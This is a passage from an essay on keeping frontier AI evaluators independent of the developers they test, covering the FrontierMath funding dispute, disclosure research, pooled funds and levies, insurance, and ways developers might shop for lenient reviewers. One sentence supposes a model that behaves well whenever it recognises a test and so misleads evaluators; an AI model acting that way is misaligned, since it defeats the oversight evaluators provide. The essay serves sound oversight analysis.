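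A contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to the post, there were more than 60 of them, and most had thought only Epoch would use their work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. In the discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader called it "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest".

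Besides the money, OpenAI's access to the benchmark was a problem. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and most of the solutions. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had access to the test that its competitors lacked. It had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted to see the promise in writing.

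Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch had asked for that permission before the November launch and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and in a fuller statement Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and open with them.

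Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also began finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This set probably matters more than the promises, because if a model does much worse on these problems than on the others, its score on the others is unreliable. SecureBio takes a similar precaution with its biology tasks, keeping some entirely private and regularly comparing models' results on them with their results on the rest.

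Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, and Epoch later published a result that its funder can't have welcomed. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had used a different set-up, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier one was false.

Earlier disclosure would have helped the mathematicians most, because they could have refused the work or asked what OpenAI would do with it. They found out only after they had handed over their problems. The case also shows that a rule relying on evaluators to disclose conflicts is weak if their contracts can prevent it. Epoch had signed a contract that let OpenAI decide when the public could learn that it was the client. A duty to disclose would need to override such clauses, or developers could write them into every agreement.

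### Can disclosure make advice worse?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) challenged the common assumption that disclosure is at worst useless. In their main experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in a series of jars. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from other students who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about the second group's conflict of interest.

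Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. The guessers' average estimates in those three groups were roughly $14, $17 and $18. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who did not know.

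The researchers suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or may feel freer to mislead people who have had fair warning. The second explanation is more worrying for AI, because an evaluator might believe that disclosing its funding had dealt with the problem, and then resolve every doubt in the developer's favor.

This experiment was unlikely to show disclosure working, though, because the advisers could not turn down the payment that created the conflict and the guessers could not punish bad advice. Later researchers changed these conditions and got more encouraging results. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang let the people who received advice pay to penalise their advisers, and found that disclosure combined with this threat greatly reduced the bias. In *Nothing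 to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they knew they would have to disclose it.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different kind of harm in the experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). People trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing now meant denying the adviser a benefit. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. A government official who reads a report at her desk is unlikely to feel much of this pressure, but one who deals with the same small group of evaluators every month might. This is a modest argument for disclosing conflicts in a public register rather than in a statement from the evaluator.

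None of these experiments involved professional evaluators or judgements about catastrophic risk, so they are a rough guide at best. They do suggest that disclosure works better when the evaluator could have avoided the tie and when somebody can act on the information. Anthropic's framework meets the second condition fairly well, because the agency could seek penalties against a developer whose evaluator was not disinterested enough. A note in a system card meets it poorly, because a reader who learns that Larch gets 60 per cent of its income from Northfield cannot tell how far to discount Larch's conclusion that a model is safe.

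### Stepping aside, selling shares and waiting

The alternatives to disclosure are meant to remove the tie or keep the person who has it away from the work. The simplest is recusal, in which that person takes no part in the evaluation. Apollo Research already practises it. Recusal works well for an ordinary employee whom a colleague can replace, but badly for an organisation's only expert on biological weapons, or for a founder, whose staff know what she owns and depend on her for promotion.

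Divestment removes the temptation altogether, and index funds are a reasonable exception because one company's fortunes barely affect them. But many experts on frontier AI acquired shares by working for the developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that a complete ban on holding shares would leave too few qualified auditors. Several of these developers are still private, so a former employee may have to wait for the company to arrange or approve a sale. The developer would then partly control when its evaluator could become independent.

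A sensible rule might therefore depend on the person's role. People who lead an evaluation, sign its conclusions or run the evaluation firm would have to sell their shares in the company being evaluated. If they could not sell at once, they would have a fixed deadline and would stay out of evaluations of that company until they had sold. Specialists could keep their shares while answering narrow technical questions, provided that the report disclosed the shares and someone who held none checked their work. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose, but it would also cover a founder who manages the firm and takes no part in the evaluation. The same rule should apply to shares in the company's direct competitors.

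A cooling-off period requires people to wait before moving from a developer to an evaluator, or the other way. When someone leaves a developer to become an evaluator, the wait gives loyalties time to fade and makes it less likely that they will test their own work. But knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, and someone who sat out two years might return with little useful expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, where a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a specific technical task instead of leading the audit. In the invented case, Larch's new engineer could explain how Northfield's safeguards work while somebody else attacked them.

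A cooling-off period for staff who leave an evaluator to join a developer makes it harder for them to use an evaluation to win a job. It also makes working for an evaluator less attractive, when METR and others already struggle to compete with developers for staff. Contracts may also be the wrong way to impose a cooling-off period, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. An evaluator there probably could not hold its staff to such a contract.

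American accounting law avoids this difficulty by restricting the firm instead of the employee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. A similar rule for AI would let a tester accept a job at Northfield, but Northfield would then have to find another evaluator for a while. Because there are so few evaluators, developers might hesitate to recruit from the ones they use. However, a developer could also use the rule to get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its senior people, so the regulator would need the power to waive the rule in such cases.

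These measures would deal reasonably well with the founder's shares and the engineer's old job, but not with Larch's largest conflict, which is that one client pays 60 per cent of everyone's wages. Nobody at Larch can step aside from that client, and waiting a year would not make the firm less dependent on it. Larch could disclose the figure, and probably should, but it would need several more clients of the same size, or income from a source other than the companies it tests, to remove the conflict.

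## How could testing be funded without a developer paying its own evaluator?

Larch, the invented firm that earned 60 per cent of its income from Northfield, could escape that dependence only if somebody else paid for more of its work. But it is hard to justify making donors or taxpayers pay the whole cost when the companies being tested are among the richest in the world. Thurnherr and colleagues set out the case that AI companies should pay most of it because they stand to gain the most from advanced models. The difficulty is getting developers' money to evaluators without giving any developer influence over the evaluator that tests it.

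A funding scheme has to specify who supplies the money and who chooses the evaluator. Most discussion is about the first question, but the second probably matters more. If a shared fund paid for every evaluation but let each developer pick the evaluator, developers could still choose lenient evaluators and leave strict ones without income, just as if they paid the evaluators directly.

Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has suggested a different rule, that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A developer would still pay for its own audit, but someone else would choose the auditor and, presumably, set the fee. This looks safer than a shared fund that lets developers choose their auditors, because the auditor would have much less reason to please the developer in the hope of another contract.

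### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list the alternatives in an appendix to their paper. Insurers or businesses that rely on AI in high-stakes work could pay for audits. A regulator could run a pool of money, or an industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy from every developer. A scheme could also combine several of these. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy might pay for many more audits. They are most interested in insurers and regulators, who have more use for an accurate answer than for one that pleases the developer. But they call for research rather than recommending any of the options, because there is so little evidence about how the options work.

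Lawmakers may require audits before there is a way to fund them independently. Illinois's SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, so the developer hires its own auditor. The White House accord commits companies to working with outside evaluators, but CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists funding among the accord's unresolved questions. Once audit firms depend on developers' fees, they will have a reason to oppose changing who pays.

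Anthropic's framework suggests pooled funding in two places but gives few details about how it would work. It doesn't set a contribution rate or specify who would run the fund. Anthropic wants evaluators to be "financially independent of any given developer", but an evaluator funded entirely by a pool from five developers would meet that description while still depending on the industry as a whole.

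### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each pay into an AI Assessment Fund. Each company could contribute, for instance, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on developing general-purpose AI, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Philanthropists could also contribute. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, so no money would pass directly from a company to the evaluator that tested it.

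An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society. It would set minimum requirements for evaluators, such as good internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It would also approve testing methods and update them as the technology changed. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to follow the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work, and to move on from a company after a fixed period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

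The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing the founding members together and providing the first money. In the longer run, Koivula and Tlaie would add formal accreditation of evaluators, cheaper insurance for companies that undergo credible assessments, and liability laws that make developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

Under the plan, the same body chooses the evaluator and controls the money, which is necessary for a fund to make much difference. The plan's weak point is enforcement. A voluntary fund can do little to a company that retaliates except expel it, and an expelled company would no longer have to contribute.

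### What would 0.05 per cent raise?

When Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025, annual capital spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. They compare the resulting contributions, roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Capital spending has since grown a great deal, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion between them in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

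| Total capital spending | Contribution if all of it counts | Contribution if a quarter counts |
|---|---|---|
| $19 billion (one company, low end) | $9.5 million | $2.4 million |
| $100 billion (one company, high end) | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| $725 billion (four companies, 2026) | $362.5 million | $90.6 million |

The middle column is certainly too high, because total capital spending includes warehouses, offices and servers unrelated to developing general-purpose AI. The quarter in the last column is only an illustration. Companies rarely publish the true share, and they would have an interest in keeping it small, so the fund would need a clear definition and someone to check the figures. Even $90.6 million would pay for about 150 audits a year at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit. That is far more than the existing evaluators could carry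 out.

Capital spending is also an awkward base because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from larger companies, so part of the cost of developing their models appears in the accounts of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A fund that counted only capital spending would charge those companies for the developers' activity. It could avoid this by charging for computing power, whether owned or rented, or by using spending on research and development. At 0.05 per cent of research and development spending, a company just above the $1 billion research threshold in Anthropic's framework would pay about $500,000, roughly the price of one basic audit.

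### The nearest precedent

AI companies have pooled money for safety work before. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund with two charitable foundations, Packard and McGovern, and two technology entrepreneurs, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Together they committed just over $10 million, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The philanthropic share was partly tied to the industry, since Tallinn had led an early investment round in Anthropic.

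Critics thought the sum was tiny. Gizmodo's *Google, Microsoft Offer Measly $10 Million to Protect the World from AI* (2023) compared it with the $4 billion that Amazon had recently put into Anthropic. In the launch announcement, the founders said they expected more contributions from other partners. Two years later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* still gave the total as over $10 million and named essentially the same contributors.

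The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024. The second round, announced in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty. Anthropic now pays Faculty, an Accenture business, directly for an evaluation. Apollo's policy rules out grants from organisations it evaluates, so it presumably regards money from a shared fund as different. That seems reasonable when several companies contribute and none of them chooses the recipient.

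However, these grants pay for research, such as new ways to detect scheming or to test whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks, and not for an evaluator to examine a particular company's model and publish a verdict. The process would also be too slow for that. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grants about a year later, and a developer may release several models in that time. A fund that paid for testing before release would need evaluators already under contract and ready to start within days.

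Control of the money has also moved closer to the industry. At first the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, handed out the grants. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported that an advisory committee of outside experts, grant specialists and AI company representatives would support Meridian. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's *Our mission* states that member companies fund it through fees and that their representatives sit on its operating board. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's independent management as a precedent for their own fund, but that arrangement was already ending when they wrote. A new fund's founding documents should therefore specify who takes over if its administrator closes.

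ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets reasoning puzzles for AI models, runs a narrower scheme that comes closer to joint payment for testing. Five frontier AI companies sponsor its latest benchmark, and an independent academic panel audits how it verifies scores. ARC Prize tests every company's model on the same hidden puzzles, so no sponsor can ask for an easier set. This arrangement works well for a standard test, but it would be much harder to set up for reviews of how a company guards its models or makes decisions, because each review would be different.

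### What compulsory payments have done elsewhere

Governments can require an industry to pay for its own oversight. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American public companies to pay a levy to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects their auditors. Each company's share depends on its market value, and the smallest companies pay nothing. Stockbrokers have also contributed since 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. A company can't easily refuse to pay, because its auditor is barred from signing a clean opinion on its accounts while the levy is overdue.

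The levy pays the inspectors of auditors but not the auditors. Copying it directly would fund the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want, but developers would still pay their own evaluators. The method of collection would also suit a testing fund, because no company negotiates its own bill and none can withhold payment because it dislikes a finding.

The companies that fund the PCAOB also seem to have little influence over it, although direct evidence is scarce. Thousands of them share the cost, so hardly any provides much of the budget. The best-known attempt to get around the board's inspectors involved hiring rather than funding. The accounting firm KPMG hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. A levy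 also gives little protection from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. Most applications for a new drug now carry a fee of more than $4 million, and companies pay further annual fees for drugs on the market. This money covers well over half of what the agency spends regulating human drugs. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't choose a more lenient US agency.

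The industry does have a say in what the FDA promises in return for the fees. The law that authorises them expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with drug companies, including review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data. Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that faster reviews had saved considerably more years of life than were lost to unsafe drugs.

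Neither study shows that a company can buy approval for a particular drug. A legislature could also set deadlines without charging fees. The more plausible worry is that an industry that provides most of a reviewer's budget can influence how the reviewer works, especially how fast. AI developers would have the same interest in quick reviews. OpenAI's proposed deadline for government tests is more generous to developers than the drug rules are to drug companies, because a developer could release its model if the tests were late, while a drug company must still wait for approval if the FDA is late.

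### Money from governments and donors

Governments can pay evaluators out of general taxation, through grants or contracts. Thurnherr and colleagues, writing about who should develop new tests, think grants let outside organisations experiment and repeat one another's work, but give the government less control over quality. A contract for joint work is easier to supervise and lets outside experts contribute without the government handing all the classified material to a private firm, but it takes more of the agency's money and staff time.

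OpenAI wants CAISI to give grants to new assessment organisations. The grants might pay for an evaluator's first staff and secure computers, but the evaluator would then need to win work from developers, so public support would fade at about the time the conflict of interest began. Government money would do more to keep evaluators independent if it paid for the evaluations themselves.

Donors currently provide much of this funding. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Donors also pay for work that a regulator needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The tests are for a consortium that works for the European AI Office. Founders Pledge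 says the office has the legal duty to enforce safety standards in this area but lacks the capacity.

Few donors give on this scale. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred among the outside evaluators' funders more often than chance would explain, and some of the money came from developers whose models the evaluators helped to test. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose. If one or two large donors lost interest in AI, several evaluators might have to shrink at the same time.

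Evaluators that receive donations may still take developers' money. Epoch AI receives large gifts, but its list of paid work for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and an evaluation for Google DeepMind. AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage leads, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but, like METR, accepts free use of the developers' models. MINT Research names six companies that provide such access.

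Some evaluators object to free work on principle. FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services so as not to subsidise private companies, and gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies. The objection is fair, because a donor who pays to test a developer's model covers a cost that arguably belongs to the developer, and has less to spend on research that no company would fund. A levy on developers would answer the objection without making each evaluator bill the company it has just examined.

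### Insurers and customers

Insurers are attractive payers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. An insurer that covered a developer against lawsuits could commission an evaluation before setting the premium, and would have no reason to want a flattering one. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from a similar arrangement. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices, among other things.

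Boilers, though, exploded often enough for insurers to learn which faults were dangerous, and one explosion could not bankrupt the association. An AI catastrophe might be unprecedented, and the damage might be unlimited. If a developer held a $500 million policy and its model contributed to a $100 billion disaster, the insurer would pay for at most 0.5% of the damage. It would have good reason to commission tests for common failures such as leaked customer data, but much less reason to pay for expensive work on the rare disasters that most concern METR or Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the global scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult, and argue that strong liability laws would be necessary.

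Insurers also compete for customers, so one that demanded six weeks of testing might lose a developer to another that accepted a questionnaire. Because an insurer pays for test results to help it set prices, it might prefer to keep them private. A law could deal with both problems by making insurance compulsory, setting a minimum level of testing, and requiring insurers to pass serious findings to a regulator.

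Hospitals, banks, government departments and other customers that use AI might pay instead. They would want to know about errors, security flaws and unreliable behaviour, since they would suffer the consequences. But if one bank paid for a thorough evaluation and published it, every other bank would benefit without paying. Customers also have little direct interest in whether a model could help a stranger build a biological weapon, so they are probably better placed to fund tests of particular products than assessments of catastrophic risk.

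### Who would pay into a voluntary fund?

Free-riding would also be a problem for an industry fund. A developer that contributed $50 million would bear that cost alone but share the main benefit, greater public confidence in AI, with competitors that contributed nothing. If the fund paid to test every developer, those competitors would get free evaluations. If it paid to test only contributors, a company could avoid both paying and being tested by staying out, which would appeal most to companies with the most to hide.

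The history of the AI Safety Fund suggests that goodwill does not overcome this problem for long. Governments could make membership more attractive by buying AI systems only from members, and insurers could charge members less. A compulsory levy would be more reliable if it applied to every developer above a published threshold. It would still leave out foreign companies that the government could not tax, and domestic companies might complain that they were paying for safety while foreign companies were not.

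A levy would not prevent one company from dominating the fund. One developer might contribute $40 million a year and four others $15 million each, with the $100 million total divided equally among ten evaluators. If the largest contributor left and the fund cut every payment by the same proportion, each evaluator would lose $4 million of its $10 million, even if it had never tested that developer. All ten would therefore depend on one company for 40 per cent of their money from the fund, well above the share treated as a threat to independence in accountants' codes. Contributions this uneven are quite likely under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, since a company that spent $100 billion would pay about five times as much as one that spent $19 billion.

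The fund could limit any contributor to a quarter of the budget. If the other four still gave $60 million, the largest could then give only $20 million, and the total would fall from $100 million to $80 million. Alternatively, the fund could accept the full $40 million and save $10 million a year. After four years it could replace the largest contribution for one year, weakening any threat by that company to leave. Binding multi-year contracts would help sooner. A compulsory levy would prevent the company from leaving, but the company could still lobby for a lower rate, and with only five or six payers it would have much more influence than any one company has at the PCAOB.

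### Who would control the fund?

A contributor with a seat on the board could influence evaluators without making threats. The board would decide which evaluators were eligible, how much they earned, and whose contracts to renew. If developer representatives held a majority, they could favour evaluators who stuck to narrow technical tests over those who asked awkward questions about the company. They could do this without rigging any reports, and might sincerely think the narrower work was better.

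Developers know which tests are feasible and what access would be unsafe, so they could advise the board in public or hold a minority of its seats, but without a vote on who evaluates whom or whose contract continues. Evaluators should not control those decisions either, since they would be awarding money to themselves. Philanthropic contributors would need the same limits as developers, since they may also prefer certain results.

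Antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors that harm competition, is another reason for developers to stay out of these decisions. If the leading AI companies jointly fixed what they would pay evaluators, they could be accused of acting as a buyers' cartel. An evaluator they had all agreed not to use might complain of a boycott. Companies might also use meetings about testing to find out when their rivals planned to release new models. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit would help address these concerns, and it probably would if it made its own decisions and kept each company's information from the others. It would not be a complete defence if developers controlled it in practice. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks the government for legal certainty when developers work together on safety, and a law that created a levy could give the fund that certainty too.

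### Would evaluators still do good work?

An evaluator that no longer needs to please a developer may still have little reason to work hard. If a fund paid a flat fee for every finished report, evaluators would profit most by doing the least work the fund would accept. In Gujarat, auditors paid from a central pool were also assigned at random and subject to surprise rechecks. A testing fund could likewise reserve part of its budget, perhaps a tenth, to have a second evaluator repeat some tests and examine the reasoning in some reports. The fund would also need staff who could judge the quality of the work, or it would end up rewarding the most polished reports.

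Evaluators would also have an incentive to please the fund. It might prefer evaluators who find dramatic dangers if it wants to prove its worth, or those who don't if it fears losing contributors. Having more than one source of money would reduce this risk. For example, a levy on developers could pay for routine evaluations, while governments and donors paid for new methods and for second opinions on the fund's own work. An evaluator in a dispute with the fund could then stay in business long enough to explain its side.

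NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, and a voluntary fund would leave much of that imbalance in place. If developers often rejected the demanding evaluators the fund appointed, the fund would probably start proposing only evaluators it expected developers to accept.

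## How could developers be kept from picking the most lenient reviewer?

A pooled fund would stop evaluators from billing the companies they test, but a developer that could reject the fund's stricter evaluators would still end up with a lenient one. A developer can shop for an evaluator by hiring one it knows to be lenient, or by consulting several in private and publishing only the most favourable report. Removing lenient evaluators would not prevent the second practice, because even strict evaluators sometimes make mistakes in a developer's favour.

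### Hiring an evaluator known to be lenient

Suppose four evaluators could test an unsafe model, and each might wrongly clear it through weak methods, haste or a wish to please. In this invented example, the chance of that is 0.05 for evaluator A, 0.10 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.50 for D.

A developer that knows these figures and wants a pass will hire D, and the unsafe model will pass half the time. If an outside body picks the evaluator at random, the chance that the model passes falls to 0.20, the average of the four. If that body excludes D before picking, the chance falls to 0.10.

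In this example, excluding D lowers the chance of error more than holding a lottery among all four evaluators. If the outside body excluded D and let the developer choose among the rest, the developer would hire C, and the chance of error would be 0.15. But if the four chances were 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30, the lottery would do better. Its chance of error would be 0.20, while excluding only the worst evaluator would leave the developer free to hire one with a 0.25 chance.

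A developer could end up with D without meaning to. Its managers may keep renewing the contracts that went smoothly, until the company employs only the evaluators who gave it the least trouble. Evaluators can anticipate this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard can't deal with this hope of future access, which an evaluator could still have after disclosing all its ties.

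There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer choosing an evaluator for its leniency. But as long as companies choose their own evaluators, critics can question the choice. Anthropic chose to work with METR, which takes no money from AI companies, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A developer publishing a favorable report would therefore benefit from being able to say that someone else picked the reviewer.

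### Consulting several in private

Now suppose that all four evaluators are equally good, and each has a 0.20 chance of wrongly clearing the unsafe model. The developer hires all of them under confidentiality agreements and publishes any report that clears the model. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. This gives the developer a better chance of a favorable report than hiring D would, even though the report it publishes is the honest work of a respectable evaluator.

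Excluding the worst evaluator would not solve this problem. If the developer privately consulted only A, B and C from the first example, the chance that at least one would clear the model would be 0.27, compared with 0.10 if one of the three were chosen at random. The cost would not deter a developer either, since a basic audit might cost $600,000, and four would come to $2.4 million.

The figure of 0.59 is an upper limit for evaluators of this quality unless their errors tend to fall on different models. If they all missed the same dangers, consulting four would help the developer no more than consulting one. The table also includes an intermediate case where all four reach the same verdict half the time and err independently the other half. The last column shows how the same overlap affects a rule requiring two evaluators to clear a model before release.

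| How the evaluators' errors are related | Chance that at least one of four clears the unsafe model | Chance that two required evaluators both clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Same verdict half the time | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Always the same verdict | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Errors that evaluators share make private consultation less useful to the developer and a second opinion less useful to the public. Such errors are probably common in AI, because evaluators often rely on the same developer documents, have the same few days for testing, and use similar methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings in which a model was tested. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might mislead every evaluator.

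Some developers may already have done something similar on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by asking users to vote between two answers. In 2025, researchers from the AI developer Cohere and several universities claimed that LM Arena let large companies test many versions of a model privately and retract the lower scores. They counted 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4, according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*. If 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would make the highest score about two standard deviations too high on average.

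LM Arena denied treating anyone unfairly, said the paper contained factual errors, and pointed out that its policy on private testing was public. Cohere also competes with the companies it criticised. Cohere's researchers proposed limiting the number of private versions and banning the retraction of scores. Both ideas would work for evaluators too.

### Would licensed verifiers solve the problem?

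Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants the government to license private organisations, known as independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes these organisations. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that the companies building frontier models also evaluate their safety and decide which failures matter and what the public should know.

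Their article criticises companies that assess themselves, rather than evaluators picked by a company. But one of its main complaints is that the organisations building the models are "also deciding what counts as passing", and a company that picks its evaluator keeps some of that power. In the invented example, a developer that hires D instead of A in effect lowers the pass mark.

Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would establish licensed verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive marketplace in which the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities. But separate entities can still depend on one another. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that under the bill and similar plans, developers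 would typically select and pay their verifiers. He expects competition among verifiers to push them towards leniency, and the studies of bond ratings and New York garages support him. Freedman and Hadfield write that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, but this comparison also supports Weil, because the companies choose the auditors who do.

Supporters of licensing reply that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government holds to account. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, present it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) partly as a way to keep decisions about values in public hands, since relying on industry for technical standards leaves too many of those decisions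 to private companies.

Weil answers that the reason for using private verifiers was that the agency lacked expertise, and it would need much of that expertise to spot a lenient one. This is a good objection, but he probably takes it too far, because rechecking some of the work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The researchers in Gujarat rechecked only a fifth of readings. The agency would still need enough experts to tell D from C.

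Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers judge the risk or hire evaluators to do it. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for harm from any danger it missed. For catastrophes too large to insure, Weil would keep public oversight, make insurers disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

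### Ratings and random assignment

Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. In the invented example, D would be rated too low to qualify, and one of A, B and C would be picked at random.

The ratings would have to identify D correctly. An evaluator's record of right and wrong verdicts would be the best guide, but would be too short to rely on. If each evaluator had examined only two unsafe models, D would have a perfect record 25 per cent of the time, and C would have made at least one mistake 28 per cent of the time.

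This is presumably why Anthropic mentions public reasoning, which an agency can judge without knowing whether the verdict was right. But agencies might then reward evaluators for writing well, or blame them for gaps that developers created. For example, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, so its published reasoning could look thin through no fault of its own. If a bad rating system excluded A instead of D, a lottery among the remaining three would have a 0.25 chance of clearing the unsafe model, which is worse than having no ratings.

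Ratings could also reward harshness. An evaluator that judged every model unsafe would never miss a danger, but its reports would be useless. An agency would need to count false alarms as well as missed dangers. It could do this by occasionally giving evaluators a mix of models with known faults and models that had passed thorough checks. Medical laboratories in the United States already have to take a similar test, in which they analyse samples and the organisers know the correct results. Building realistic faulty models would be expensive, and evaluators' performance on planted faults may not predict their performance on natural ones, but the results would still be better evidence of an evaluator's skill than the prose style of its reports.

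A lottery could also assign an evaluator with the wrong expertise. If D is a cyber security firm and the danger is biological, its 0.50 chance of error might have nothing to do with leniency. Holding a separate draw for each specialty, among evaluators qualified in it, would solve this. Each draw might include only two or three evaluators, but the developer still could not choose among them. Nor could it withhold the next contract from a strict evaluator, though it could answer questions slowly or give as little access as the rules allowed.

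Developers would probably ask for a right to refuse an assigned evaluator. Allowing even one refusal without a reason would weaken the lottery considerably. In the invented example, a developer that drew A, B or C would refuse and draw again from the other three, hoping to get D. The chance of clearing the unsafe model would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. With unlimited refusals, the developer would always get D. A fairer rule would let developers object on grounds such as weak security or ties to a competitor, and let the agency decide.

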